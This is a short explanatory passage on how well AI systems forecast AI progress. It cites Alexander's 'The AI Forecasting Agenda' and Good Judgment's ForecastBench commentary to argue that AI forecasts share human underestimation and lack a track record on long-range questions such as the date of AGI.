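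AI systems that forecast other subjects well may not forecast AI progress well. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) calls AI progress an anomaly because forecasting methods that work well elsewhere seem to fail on it. He says the best human forecasters and the best AI systems have both underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and OpenAI released a solution in September. AI systems learn from past data and from what people have written, so they may well share people's errors on this subject. If they do, averaging their forecasts with people's would do little to correct those errors.

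There is even less evidence on distant dates. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that the questions resolved so far are mostly those with the shortest waits. AI systems have been competitive for about a year, so none can have a record on forecasts five or ten years ahead. Asking today's models about 2015 to 2025 wouldn't provide one, because they may have learned the answers in training. An AI forecast is an easy way to get a second opinion on a question about AI next quarter, but it has no more of a track record on the date of AGI than anyone else's forecast.
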